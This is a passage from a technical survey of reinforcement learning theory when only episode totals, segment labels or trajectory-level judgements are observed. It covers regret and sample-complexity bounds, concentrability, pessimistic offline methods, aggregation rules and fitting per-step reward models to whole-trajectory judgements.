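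The main difficulty is that the learner chooses a policy based on the visits it expects, but the true transitions produce somewhat different visits. Cohen and colleagues treat this as a problem in which each choice is distorted before it takes effect. They limit the total distortion by updating the estimated transitions whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair at some step doubles. The resulting regret is proportional to √K, but with high powers of H, S and A.

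Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, reduce those powers considerably. Standard methods compare actions by Q(s, a), the expected loss from the current step onwards. A learner that sees only totals can't measure this directly. It can, however, estimate U(s, a), the expected loss over the whole episode given that the agent takes action a in state s at that step. The two differ by the expected loss before that step:

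U(s, a) = Q(s, a) + W(s).

W(s) doesn't depend on a because, under a memoryless policy, the choice of action in s carries no information about how the agent got there. Comparing actions by U therefore gives the same answer as comparing them by Q.

In the two-step example, suppose the agent picks its first action at random. If it then takes action 1, its average total is (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, and if it takes action 2, the average is (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5. The difference of 2 equals y₂ − y₁. W, the average first-step reward, can't be determined from the totals, but the learner doesn't need it.

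To estimate U for a pair at a given step, the learner divides the episode's total loss by the probability of visiting that pair at that step, and uses 0 if it didn't visit the pair then. This estimate is correct on average. The learner then makes actions with high estimated loss less likely, and adds a bonus to encourage exploration.

### What seeing only totals costs

The table gives the bounds for losses or rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, where both losses and transitions may depend on the step. Lancewicki and Mansour adjust the result of Efroni and colleagues by counting each combination of state and step as a separate state, and the table's per-step bound for random losses has the same adjustment. The table also includes a result from *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Cassel, Luo and colleagues, 2024).

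| Feedback and method | Losses | Transitions | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals, Efroni and colleagues | Random | Unknown | H^3.5 S² A^1.5 √K |
| Totals, Cassel and colleagues | Random | Unknown | H^3.5 S² A^1.5 √K |
| Totals, Cohen and colleagues | Adversarial | Unknown | H⁵S⁶A^2.5 √K |
| Totals, Lancewicki and Mansour | Adversarial | Unknown | H³S√(AK) |
| Totals, Lancewicki and Mansour | Adversarial | Known | H²√(SAK) |
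| Per-step losses | Random | Unknown | H^1.5 √(SAK) |
| Per-step losses | Adversarial | Unknown | H²S√(AK) |
| Per-step losses | Adversarial | Known | H√(SAK) |

The effect of seeing only totals is clearest when the learner knows the transitions and the losses are adversarial. Lancewicki and Mansour prove that no learner can guarantee regret below the order of H²√(SAK), which matches their upper bound when SA is at least H². With per-step losses, the best possible order is H√(SAK). Seeing only totals therefore multiplies the regret by H, so reaching the same average shortfall takes about H² times as many episodes, or 400 times as many when each episode has 20 steps.

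A rough calculation shows where the extra H can come from. Suppose there is one state, the best action at each step has an expected loss ε lower than the others, and a random shock of size about 1 affects every step of an episode equally. The total includes the shock H times, so testing the A actions takes about A(H/ε)² episodes, during which the learner loses about Hε more per episode than it would with the best actions. If the testing takes all K episodes, ε is about H√(A/K) and the regret is about H²√(AK). If the learner sees each loss separately, each observation includes the shock only once, and the same calculation gives H√(AK).

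Lancewicki and Mansour extend a lower bound of this form to S states by sending the agent to a random state at the start of each episode and keeping it there. Each state is then a separate problem with about K/S episodes, and the regrets add up to H²√(SAK).

How much regret increases from seeing only the total is less certain when the transitions are unknown. The lower bound for totals still holds, but it is smaller than the upper bound of H³S√(AK) by a factor of H√S. The optimal rate for adversarial per-step losses is also unknown in this case. The upper bounds in the table differ by a factor of H, but this doesn't prove that the optimal rates for the two kinds of feedback differ by that much.

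The bounds describe the worst case. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs with Aggregate* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that also does better on easier problems. It estimates how much worse each action is than the policy's average choice in that state, and the unknown loss before that step cancels out of the estimate. If losses come from a fixed distribution, regret grows logarithmically with K when the learner knows the transitions, and as log² K when it doesn't. If an adversary chooses the losses, the same algorithm has regret of order √K. Learners with per-step feedback can achieve the same combination of logarithmic and √K growth.

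With known transitions, the logarithmic bound is roughly the sum of log K/Δ(s, a) over the suboptimal actions, where Δ(s, a) is the loss from taking action a once in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After a million episodes, log K is about 14 and √K is 1,000. But if Δ is 0.001 for some action, its term is about 14,000, so the logarithmic bound is useful only when the differences between actions are large enough or there are very many episodes. Ito and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, but its sum includes only states that an optimal policy visits.

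### When there are too many states to list

All the tabular bounds grow with the number of states. Cassel and colleagues avoid this by assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. They prove a regret bound of order √(d⁵H⁷K). LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for the same kind of environment with per-step rewards, has a bound of order √(d³H⁴K), which is smaller by a factor of dH^1.5.

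Cassel and colleagues, like Efroni and colleagues, add random noise to the estimated rewards. A single noisy estimate is optimistic only with some constant probability, which makes the analysis difficult. Cassel and colleagues therefore draw several independent sets of noise, compute a policy for each and follow the one with the highest estimated value. If each draw has at least a 1/9 chance of being optimistic enough, the chance that 50 draws all fail is at most (8/9)⁵⁰, or about 0.3%. The number of draws needs to grow only logarithmically with K.

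### Splitting an episode into segments

A compromise between one total and a reward at every step is to split each episode into m equal segments and give feedback after each. For example, a human judge might rate how a car passes through a junction and then how it parks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) study how much faster the agent then learns, assuming that mean rewards are fixed and the same at every step.

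Splitting an episode into m segments helps little if the feedback is the sum of the rewards in each segment. With known transitions, Du and colleagues prove an upper bound of order SA√(HK) and a lower bound of order √(SAHK), and neither depends on m except through logarithms. More segments give more observations, but each one covers fewer steps. When the noise is independent at each step, the sum of the m segment totals is as noisy as an episode total observed directly.

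This doesn't conflict with the factor of H for adversarial losses, where a single shock can affect every step. The upper and lower bounds for segments differ by a factor of √(SA), so splitting could still help by up to that factor, which is 20 for an environment with 100 states and 4 actions. In an experiment with 3 states, 5 actions and 100 steps, regret was almost constant for small m and fell slightly for large m.

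Segments matter far more when the feedback is only "good" or "bad". Du and colleagues assume that a segment with hidden total z gets the label "good" with probability

μ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

This curve is steep near 0 and almost flat far from it. Suppose two robots have hidden episode totals of 10 and 9. Their probabilities of a good label are 0.99995 and 0.99988, and we need about 28,000 episodes from each robot before the standard error of the observed difference is as small as the true difference. If we split each episode into ten equal segments and label each one separately, the hidden totals per segment are 1 and 0.9, and the probabilities of a good label are 0.73 and 0.71. We then need only about 100 episodes from each robot.

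Du and colleagues prove that regret under binary labels grows roughly as exp(HR/2m), where R is the largest possible size of a per-step reward. Their lower bound has almost the same exponent once K is large enough, so no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth. In their experiment, H was 100 and R was 0.5, which makes the exponential factor about 3.5 with 20 segments and about 7 × 10¹⁰ with one. The measured regret rose sharply as the number of segments fell.

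Their learner tries to maximise the hidden reward, and uses the labels only as evidence about that reward. If the goal were to get good labels, choosing the robot with a total of 9 would reduce the number of good labels by less than 0.0001 per episode.

### One good-or-bad label for the whole trajectory

Chatterji and colleagues do make the labels the goal, so the learner tries to maximise its success rate. In their general model, each trajectory τ has a list of d features φ(τ), which need not be sums over steps, and the probability of success is

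P(good | τ) = μ(w · φ(τ)),

where w is a list of unknown weights.

This model assumes that the learner knows the features and a limit B on the size of the weights, and that success depends on the trajectory only through those features, following this particular S-shaped curve. A designer who doesn't know which features matter could use a separate feature for every trajectory, but one term of the regret bound grows as d^3.5, where d is the number of features, so the bound would be useless for all but the shortest episodes.

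The algorithm fits the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. It then adds one bonus for trajectories whose success rate is uncertain and another for state-action pairs it has rarely tried, and chooses the history-based policy with the highest optimistic success rate. The regret is proportional to √K, but the factor multiplying √K can grow as e^(B/2), again because labels carry little information where the curve is flat.

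Chatterji and colleagues don't guarantee that the learner can find this policy in a reasonable time. They give an efficient version under additional assumptions:

- The features of a trajectory are sums of features of its individual steps.
- Features from different steps don't overlap.
- Some policy can explore each direction in the space of features.

The efficient version sometimes follows a separate exploration policy, and its regret grows as K^(2/3). Ignoring other factors, the average shortfall per episode after a million episodes is about 0.01, compared with 0.001 if regret grew as √K.

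The first assumption excludes the feature "the two actions differ", so this efficient version does not cover the XOR task. The best policy may still need memory, but only of the sum so far. The guarantee of efficient computation therefore covers only a narrow class of non-additive scores.

### Grades instead of pass or fail

*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) replaces the binary label with a grade from 0 to M − 1. Each grade i has its own unknown weights wᵢ and occurs with probability proportional to exp(wᵢ · φ(τ)). The learner tries to maximise the expected grade.

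Grades allow finer distinctions than pass or fail. If one policy always earns a 2 and another always earns a 3, both pass when the pass mark is 2, but their grades show that the second is better. Grades also change the goal, because the learner is now rewarded for turning a 2 into a 3.

Elahi and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √K for known transitions. This is the same rate as for binary labels, and no theorem compares the two, so the bound doesn't show that grades speed up learning. The bound also requires the data to determine all the weights, which is impossible in the model as they write it. Adding the same list of numbers to the weights of every grade multiplies all the exponentials by the same amount and leaves every probability unchanged. Much like the constant that can move between steps in an episode total, this ambiguity doesn't affect the choice of policy. Fixing the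 weights of one grade at 0 would remove it, though the learner would still need sufficiently varied trajectories to determine the other weights.

The policy required by Elahi and colleagues' theory may depend on the full history and be hard to compute. In practice, they suggest searching only memoryless policies with standard methods such as policy gradients. This makes the search easier but gives up any advantage of memory.

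### When a total can hide an easy problem

Learners can also generalise across many states without linear features. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study when a learner that sees only outcomes can explore with a reasonable number of episodes. Their learner chooses value and reward functions from whatever classes it is given, such as neural networks of a certain form.

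Their answer depends on coverability, which measures how much the state-action pairs visited can vary between policies. An environment has coverability C if there is a single distribution over state-action pairs that gives every pair at least 1/C of the probability with which any policy visits it at a given step. C is at most the number of state-action pairs, but it can be much smaller, for example if most states are hard to reach under any policy.

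Chen and colleagues prove that about CH³/ε² episodes are enough to find a policy within ε of the best, ignoring logarithmic factors that include the size of the function classes. The classes must contain the true functions and satisfy completeness, which roughly means that working back one step from any value function in the class gives another function in the class. If transitions are deterministic, completeness is unnecessary and the computation becomes much easier.

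They also prove that some problems need exponentially more episodes with outcome feedback than with per-step rewards. A password puzzle shows how this can happen. At the first step, the agent enters a password of 30 binary digits and receives a reward equal to the fraction of digits that are correct. At the second step, it loses that reward unless the whole password was correct. The total is therefore 1 for the correct password and 0 for any other.

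An agent that sees both rewards and knows these rules can enter any password, then change one digit at a time to see whether the first reward rises or falls. It needs at most 31 attempts to learn the password and enter it. For an agent that sees only the total, a wrong guess rules out only that one password. There are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible passwords, so it needs about half a billion attempts on average.

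Both agents have the same goal, and a per-step reward expresses it. The puzzle is also consistent with the upper bounds for totals, because the first step has about a billion actions and C is equally large. The per-step learner succeeds quickly because the first reward has a simple structure across passwords. The second reward cancels that structure out of the total.

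## Learning from recorded trajectories with one label each

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has a fixed set of recorded trajectories, such as hospital treatment histories or old attempts at proofs, and cannot try new actions. Often each record has a single label, such as whether the patient recovered or the proof was accepted. The learner may then need more records than it would with a reward at every step. The number of extra records depends on how well the records cover the behaviour of a good policy and how much one label reveals about individual steps.

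### Covering steps and covering trajectories

Concentrability measures how poorly the data policy, which produced the records, covers another policy, called the target. The state-action concentrability C is the largest ratio, over all steps and state-action pairs, of the target's probability of visiting the pair at that step to the data policy's probability of doing so. Trajectory concentrability is the largest such ratio for whole trajectories.

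The trajectory concentrability can be much larger than C. An example is a chain of 20 steps with one state per step and two actions, neither of which affects the next state. The data policy chooses each action with probability 1/2, and the target policy always takes action 1. At each step, the target policy takes action 1 twice as often as the data policy does, so C is 2. But the data policy produces the target policy's only trajectory with probability 1/2²⁰, so the trajectory concentrability is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

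State-action concentrability is never larger than trajectory concentrability. The probability of visiting a state-action pair is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories through it, so the pair's ratio is a weighted average of those trajectories' ratios.

With per-step rewards, the learner can estimate the reward of each pair separately, so it only needs C to be small. With totals, it seems to need a stronger condition, because the fitted reward might be too high at one step and too low at another, with the errors cancelling in the recorded totals. A new policy could combine the steps differently, so that the errors no longer cancel. If trajectory concentrability determined the number of records needed, learning from totals would be infeasible for long episodes.

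### Filling in the missing rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that state-action concentrability is enough when the label is the sum of hidden per-step rewards. Their method turns a set of records with totals into one with step rewards:

1. Split the records into two halves.
2. In the first half, find the per-step reward function whose sums best match the recorded totals, by least squares.
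3. In the second half, write the fitted reward next to every step.
4. Run any offline method designed for per-step rewards on the second half.

Their Theorem 1 bounds the error that the second step introduces. Suppose that totals lie between 0 and 1, that there are n records, and that the learner chooses from a finite list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. For any target policy, the difference between its true value and its value under the fitted reward is then at most of order

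H^1.5 √(C/n),

leaving out a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. To make this error smaller than ε, the learner needs on the order of H³C/ε² records. The number grows with a power of the horizon, not exponentially.

### Why the errors cannot stay hidden

A two-step chain shows the idea of the proof. Suppose the fitted reward for action 1 is 1 too high at the first step and 1 too low at the second, while both rewards for action 2 are correct. The errors cancel if the agent takes action 1 twice, but the total is 1 too high for action 1 followed by action 2, and 1 too low for the reverse. If the data policy chooses each action with equal probability at each step, the fitted total is wrong for half the records. Errors cancel in all four trajectories only when the same constant is added to both actions' rewards at one step and subtracted from both at the other, which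 is harmless.

For longer episodes with many states, the argument uses the Markov property, which says that under a memoryless data policy, what happens before a state is independent of what happens after it, given that state. If the error before the state varied a lot between trajectories, the error in the total would too. So if the totals have small errors, the error before each well-visited state must be nearly constant, and the error after it must be nearly the negative of that constant. The same constants apply to a target policy that passes through the same states, so its errors also cancel. Some states may break this pattern, but the data policy rarely visits them, and the target policy visits them at most C times as often.

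Jia and colleagues call the result the change of trajectory measure lemma. Under the lemma, the mean squared error of the totals under the target policy is at most about H³C times that under the data policy. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) simplified the proof and reduced the dependence on H in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*. In their version, the square of the average error under the target policy is at most HC times the mean squared error under the data policy.

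For the chain, the sharper inequality takes only a few lines. Let M be the average error in the total under the data policy, and let vₕ be the variance of the error at step h. The data policy chooses its actions independently, so its mean squared error is

M² + Σ vₕ.

Changing to the target policy shifts the average error at step h by some amount xₕ. Because the target takes no action more than C times as often as the data policy does, xₕ² is at most (C − 1)vₕ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

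(M + Σ xₕ)² ≤ [1 + H(C − 1)] × [M² + Σ vₕ].

The left side is the square of the target's average error, and the first bracket on the right is at most HC.

None of this works unless the data policy is memoryless. Suppose the records of the two-step chain come from two robots, one that always takes action 1 and another that always takes action 2. Each action appears in half the records at each step, so C is still 2. But no record mixes the two actions, and the faulty reward from the first example fits every total perfectly while overrating the policy "1, then 2" by 1. Per-step rewards would reveal the error. This assumption is more restrictive than it looks, because pooling records from several sources is common.

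The result also adds little for a language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is all the text so far, so the last state and action identify the whole trajectory, and the two kinds of concentrability are equal. Jia and colleagues point this out for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on comparisons between answers without fitting a separate reward. Their improved guarantee for that method helps in settings such as robotics, where many trajectories pass through the same state.

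They conclude that if step labels work better than outcome labels in practice, the cause is probably the algorithms rather than a lack of information in the data. The theorem supports this, up to powers of H, when rewards are additive, the data has good coverage, and the policy that collected it is memoryless.

### Step rewards from restarts

A learner that can restart the environment from any state has another way to get step rewards from outcomes. It picks some policy μ, starts from a given state and action, lets μ finish the episode, and averages the outcomes over many runs. This estimates Q(s, a), the expected future reward from taking action a in state s and following μ afterwards. Some developers then use Q itself as the step reward. Others use the advantage

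A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the expected future reward if μ also chooses the action in s.

Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy μ is a valid step reward. Since Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the average V of the next state, each advantage is the true reward plus the expected change in V. When the advantages are summed along a trajectory, the values of V at the intermediate states cancel on average, so the expected sum for any policy π is V(π) − V(μ). Since V(μ) is the same for every π, the advantage and the true reward rank all policies in the same order.

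Q-functions don't have this property. Jia and colleagues give an example in which an agent enters a left or a right room and then takes action 1 or 2 there. Only the second step earns a reward. The policy μ enters the left room and would take action 2 in either room.

| Trajectory | True return | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, action 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Left, action 2 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
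| Right, action 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Right, action 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

An agent that maximises the sum of Q goes right and earns 2/3 when it could have earned 1. The Q-function counts the reward that μ would get in the right room twice, once when the agent enters and again when it acts there. The advantages match the true returns exactly, because μ earns 0.

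The agent has to maximise the sum of the advantages over the whole episode. If it took the action with the larger advantage at each step, it would also go right, because 1/2 is more than 0. If the root-mean-square error of the estimated advantages is e, the resulting policy loses at most 2He√C, plus whatever the planning method loses. C has to cover every policy, relative to the states and actions where the learner measured the error.

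A valid reward may still be hard to estimate. If μ almost always fails, most of its advantages are close to 0, and the learner needs many runs to find the few that are not. Some environments also don't allow restarts. For example, a hospital cannot return a patient to last week's condition to try a different drug.

### The cost of one label per trajectory

Without restarts, actions that few records contain can easily mislead a learner, because a reward model may overrate such an action by chance and the planner will then choose it. The basic method of Jia and colleagues therefore needs good coverage of every policy the planner might return. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the least favourable explanation that still fits the data. Jia and colleagues show that a pessimistic method needs good coverage of only the best policy.

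Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, build pessimism into an algorithm called OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic). It starts with a policy that chooses at random and repeats two steps:

1. Choose a reward function and a value function together. The rewards should add up to the recorded labels, the values should be consistent with the rewards, and within those limits the current policy should look as bad as possible compared with the recorded actions.
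2. Make actions with high estimated values more likely.

After K rounds, the agent draws one of the K policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

Ren and Xie assume that each step's mean reward lies between 0 and 1, so the total lies between 0 and H. The label may be noisy as long as its average equals the true total. If the learner's function classes are rich enough, on the order of H⁴C/ε² records are enough for OPAC to come within ε of the best policy, ignoring logarithmic factors.

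This result and Theorem 1 of Jia and colleagues must use the same scale to be comparable. Multiplying totals between 0 and 1 by H, the number of steps per episode, also multiplies the error by H, so H³C/ε² becomes H⁵C/ε². OPAC's bound is then smaller by a factor of H. Its proof uses the sharper lemma of Yuan and colleagues.

Ren and Xie prove that no method can improve on the power of H, since some problems require on the order of H⁴/ε² records even when C is at most 2. Their example is again the chain with one state per step and two actions, and the data policy again chooses each action by tossing a coin. At each step, one action has mean reward (1 + Δ)/2 and the other has (1 − Δ)/2, where Δ is small. The label is H with probability (total mean reward)/H and 0 otherwise.

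Switching one action changes the total by Δ, so it changes the probability of the high label by Δ/H. To detect a difference that small, the learner needs about (H/Δ)² records. With fewer, it can do little better than guess at every step, and it loses about HΔ/2. Setting this loss equal to ε makes Δ about ε/H, so the learner needs about H⁴/ε² records.

The theorem is informative about growth, but not about particular sample sizes. For H = 100, its proof requires at least 640,000 records, and at that size it guarantees a shortfall of only about 0.012 out of a possible 100.

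Ren and Xie cite an earlier lower bound of order H³/ε² for records with a reward at every step. They conclude that having only one label per trajectory adds a factor of H to the data needed, entirely because H rewards are compressed into one number. A lower bound alone cannot show that step rewards reduce the data needed. That also requires a method that achieves H³, and such methods exist for environments small enough to list state by state.

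The label in the hard example is also noisier than a sum of separate step rewards. The table shows how much this matters by varying what the records of that chain contain. It ignores constant factors.

| What each record contains | Records needed | With H = 20 and ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A reward of 0 or 1 at each step, with independent noise | H²/ε² | 400 |
| The sum of those rewards | H³/ε² | 8,000 |
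| One label that is either 0 or H | H⁴/ε² | 160,000 |

Recording only the sum of the rewards multiplies the number of records needed by H, and replacing the sum with an all-or-nothing label multiplies it by H again. If the totals had no noise, as Jia and colleagues assume, about H records with sufficiently varied actions would be enough, because the learner could solve for the rewards as a system of linear equations. Labels such as "the patient recovered" are closer to the last row of the table.

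### Comparisons instead of scores

A record may also consist of two trajectories and a judgement about which is better. Ren and Xie assume that a judge prefers the first trajectory with probability

1/(1 + e^(−γD)),

where D is the first trajectory's total minus the second's, and γ measures how consistently the judge picks the better one. OPAC then needs only one change, which is to fit the rewards to the comparisons by logistic regression.

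The constants of the preference model also depend on H, although Ren and Xie describe the guarantee as keeping the same dependence on H and C up to these constants. If γ is large, the judge almost always picks the better trajectory, so the comparisons give little information about how much better it is, and if γ is small, the choices are nearly random. For H = 20, their formula gives a bound of about a billion times H⁴C/ε² comparisons when γ is 1, and at least 1,800 times H⁴C/ε² for any γ. Even the most favourable γ, which is proportional to 1/H, adds a factor of H², so the bound grows at least as fast as H⁶. This is only an upper bound, so comparisons may be more informative in practice.

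### When every step must succeed

So far the label has been an estimate of the sum of the step rewards. Ren and Xie also study labels that combine the step rewards by a different rule, which the learner knows. The goal is then to maximise the expected label. One such rule multiplies step rewards of 0 or 1, so the label is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise.

They prove that a learner may then need on the order of 2^H records. In the chain, one of the two actions at each step is correct, and the learner doesn't know which. The data policy tosses a coin at each step. Whatever method the learner uses, for some choice of correct actions its expected shortfall after n records is at least

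¼ × (1 − n/2^(H−1)).

The best policy has a value of 1. With H = 20, the learner needs more than 2¹⁸ = 262,144 records to get the expected shortfall below 1/8.

As in the password puzzle, each failure rules out only one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences, so the learner can only guess among the rest until a success appears in the data. A direct calculation shows that the learner needs about 2.2 million records, more than the theorem requires, because the records must contain a success with a probability of about 7/8.

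If the records showed whether each step succeeded, the learner would need only one trajectory. It would repeat the action at each step that succeeded and take the other action at each step that failed.

State-action concentrability is only 2 in this example, so coverage of single steps no longer guarantees that learning is feasible. If the label is a sum over steps, a better action at one step raises the average label no matter what happens at the other steps. When the label is a product, that action affects it only if the other 19 steps all succeed, which happens in one record out of 524,288.

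This is consistent with the results for sums, even though a per-step reward can express the all-success goal if the discount drops to 0 after a failure. Turning that into an ordinary sum requires a state that records whether any step has failed. The best policy is always in the "no failure yet" state, while the data policy is still in it after the last step only once in 2²⁰ episodes. With this larger state, the state-action concentrability is also 2²⁰, and the bounds for sums become exponential too.

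### Which other goals are tractable

Ren and Xie identify a class of rules for which the number of records stays manageable. The rule must work backwards one step at a time, and the value from a step onwards must be an affine function of the value of what follows:

value = a(r) × (future value) + b(r),

where r is the reward at the current step and a(r) lies between 0 and 1. For a sum, a(r) = 1 and b(r) = r. For all-success, a(r) = r and b(r) = 0.

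The affine form lets the learner plan with averages because, when the next state is random, applying an affine rule to the average future value gives the same result as averaging the rule's results. Taking the maximum reward in the episode doesn't have this property. If the current reward is 1/2 and the future maximum is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the final result is 1/2 or 1, which averages to 3/4, but applying the rule to the average future maximum gives 1/2.

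This is the same form that Bowling and colleagues derived from their axioms, with b(r) as the per-step reward and a(r) as the step-dependent discount. A per-step reward can therefore express every goal that Ren and Xie's theorem covers, provided the discount may vary. The theorem does not cover every goal that such a reward can express, as the all-success task shows.

Two coefficients measure what else can go wrong, and the number of records in their bound grows in proportion to each:

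- **The reward process coefficient, κ.** Take two candidate reward functions and divide the squared difference between their step rewards by the squared difference between their labels, both averaged over the data. κ is the largest such ratio. A large κ means that very different step rewards produce almost the same labels. In the all-success chain, two sequences that differ at every step give a ratio of H × 2^(H−1), which is about 10 million for H = 20.
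- **The Bellman inverse coefficient, χ.** This makes the same kind of comparison for one step of backward planning. For sums it is 1, because a difference in reward changes the value by the same amount. For all-success, planning multiplies the difference by the chance of completing all later steps, which may be tiny.

A rule can have the affine form and still lose information that the learner needs. Under a "game over" rule, the agent adds up its rewards up to and including the first one that is zero or negative, and later rewards don't count. Over ten steps, a trajectory that starts with rewards of 1, 1 and −1 gets a label of 1 whatever follows, and so does a trajectory with ten rewards of 0.1, so the label doesn't distinguish an early disaster from steady progress. The theorem requires a and b to change gradually, so it doesn't cover this rule, in which a(r) jumps from 0 to 1.

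Low coefficients are sufficient for efficient learning but not necessary. For sums, κ as defined is infinite whenever the candidates include two reward functions that differ only by a harmless constant moved from one step to another. Ren and Xie handle sums with a separate argument. In their example with the maximum rule, the last reward is always 1 and every earlier reward is lower, so the labels carry no information about the earlier rewards and κ is infinite. But every policy that stays within the recorded states and actions has a value of exactly 1, so no learning is needed to choose among them.

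### Expressible goals and learnable goals

A per-step reward can express the all-success goal, at least with a varying discount, but learning that goal from outcome labels can take exponentially many records. The two-step XOR task, in which the two actions must differ, is the reverse case. No per-step reward can express it, but its score can be learned in full from four labelled trajectories, one for each pair of actions. If the data policy chooses between the two actions with equal probability at each step, it takes about eight records on average to see all four pairs.

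Part of this difference comes from episode length, since a two-step all-success task is easy too. For a fairer comparison, suppose the score on the 20-step chain is 1 if the first and last actions differ. By the same argument as for XOR, no per-step reward can express this goal. Suppose also that the learner only has to choose among rules that compare the actions at two steps and give a score of 1 either when they match or when they differ. There are 190 pairs of steps and two rules for each, so there are 380 candidates. Each random record rules out about half of the wrong ones, so after 20 records the chance that any wrong candidate remains is below 0.04%. The all-success task on the same chain needs more than 262,144 records.

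In the fourth combination, a task breaks the fifth axiom and random records rarely succeed. For example, an agent might succeed only if it follows a hidden sequence at every step or does the opposite at every step. This breaks the axiom because the first action determines whether the agent should follow the sequence or do the opposite from then on. Only one random record in 524,288 succeeds.

| Goal on a 20-step chain | Can a per-step reward express it? | Can the learner find it from a moderate number of outcome labels? |
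|---|---|---|
| Maximise a sum of step rewards | Yes | Yes |
| Match a hidden sequence at every step | Yes, with a varying discount | No |
| Take different actions at two unknown steps | No | Yes |
| Match a hidden sequence at every step or at none | No | No |

Whether a per-step reward can express a goal depends on whether the right action at one step changes with what the agent did at another. The number of labels the learner needs depends on how many candidate goals each label rules out, and so on what the learner already knows. If the designer told the learner the hidden sequence in the second row, the learner would need no records, but whether a per-step reward could express the goal would not change.

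## Fitting per-step reward models to judgements of whole trajectories

The guarantees for offline learning assume that the learner knows how the step rewards combine into the label. In practice, the label often comes from a person or a program that judges a whole trajectory or a short clip, and nobody knows how the judge weighed the steps. Developers usually train a neural network to output one number per step so that the sums match the judgements. An ordinary reinforcement learning method then uses these numbers as rewards.

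Many judges compare two clips instead of scoring each one. The standard model, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, adds up the network's outputs for each clip and uses an S-shaped logistic curve to turn the difference between the two sums into the probability that a judge prefers one clip to the other. *VARP* (2025) uses this model on comparisons by a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people also mark their reasons for preferring a clip, but the network still predicts a clip's reward by combining per-step predictions.

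If the network takes only the current state and action as input, the sums of its outputs over trajectories are additive scores, so the limits on what per-step rewards can express also apply to what the network can learn from the judge.

### An additive fit to the XOR scores

For the XOR scores, the least-squares fit to equal numbers of all four trajectories predicts 1/2 for each, because both actions have an average score of 1/2 in both states. The learned reward therefore doesn't distinguish high-scoring trajectories from low-scoring ones, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. The same happens with comparisons. If the judge prefers the mixed trajectory to the uniform one at the same rate in all four pairs, the best additive fit predicts a 50% chance for either trajectory in every comparison.

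If the data contain no examples of action 2 in both states, the model can match the other three scores exactly by giving action 1 a reward of 0 and action 2 a reward of 1 in both states. It then predicts a score of 2 for the missing trajectory, so an agent that maximises the learned reward takes action 2 twice and gets a true score of 0. An offline learner cannot discover this mistake. A learner that collects new data will discover it, but refitting to equal numbers of all four trajectories brings back the useless prediction of 1/2.

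### Testing whether scores add up

Additive scores satisfy

F₁₁ + F₂₂ = F₁₂ + F₂₁,

where Fᵢⱼ is the score for action i followed by action j. The XOR scores fail this test, with 0 on the left and 2 on the right.

The same test works for longer episodes. When two trajectories pass through the same state at the same step, swapping everything that happens from that state onwards gives two new trajectories. If the score is additive, the new pair has the same combined score as the old pair. If every possible swap leaves the combined score unchanged, the score is a sum of per-step rewards, though these may have to depend on the step number. A designer can check only a sample of swaps, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

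Judgements are noisy, so the two sides will rarely match exactly. With n yes-or-no judgements of each of the four trajectories, the standard error of the difference between the two sides is at most 1/√n. With 25 judgements each, it is at most 0.2, so a gap of 2 is easy to detect.

If the label depends on a hidden sum through an S-shaped (logistic) curve, the test for additivity must use log-odds instead of probabilities. Suppose the four hidden sums are 0, 2, 2 and 4. They are additive, since 0 + 4 = 2 + 2. The success rates are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, which fail the test because 0.50 + 0.98 = 1.48 and 0.88 + 0.88 = 1.76. Converting the rates to log-odds restores the equality.

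### Spreading a final score over the steps

Other researchers start from a reward that arrives only at the end of an episode and try to spread it over the steps that led to it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), an influential example, trains an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, to predict the final return at every step. The reward for each step is the change in the prediction. For example, if picking up a key raises the predicted return from 0.2 to 0.8, the agent gets 0.6 at once instead of waiting until it opens the door.

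According to *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), the loss combines the squared error of the last prediction with the average squared error of the predictions along the way. The changes from one prediction to the next add up to the predicted return, and RUDDER adds any error as a correction at the end, so the total equals the true return. The optimal policies therefore stay the same even if the network predicts badly, but bad predictions slow down learning.

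In the ideal redistribution, the expected future reward after each step is zero, so the learner can judge an action by its average immediate reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that such a redistribution generally has to depend on the previous state and action as well as the current ones. In the XOR task with random actions, the predicted return is 1/2 after the first action and 1 or 0 after the second. The second reward is therefore +1/2 if the actions differ and −1/2 if they match.

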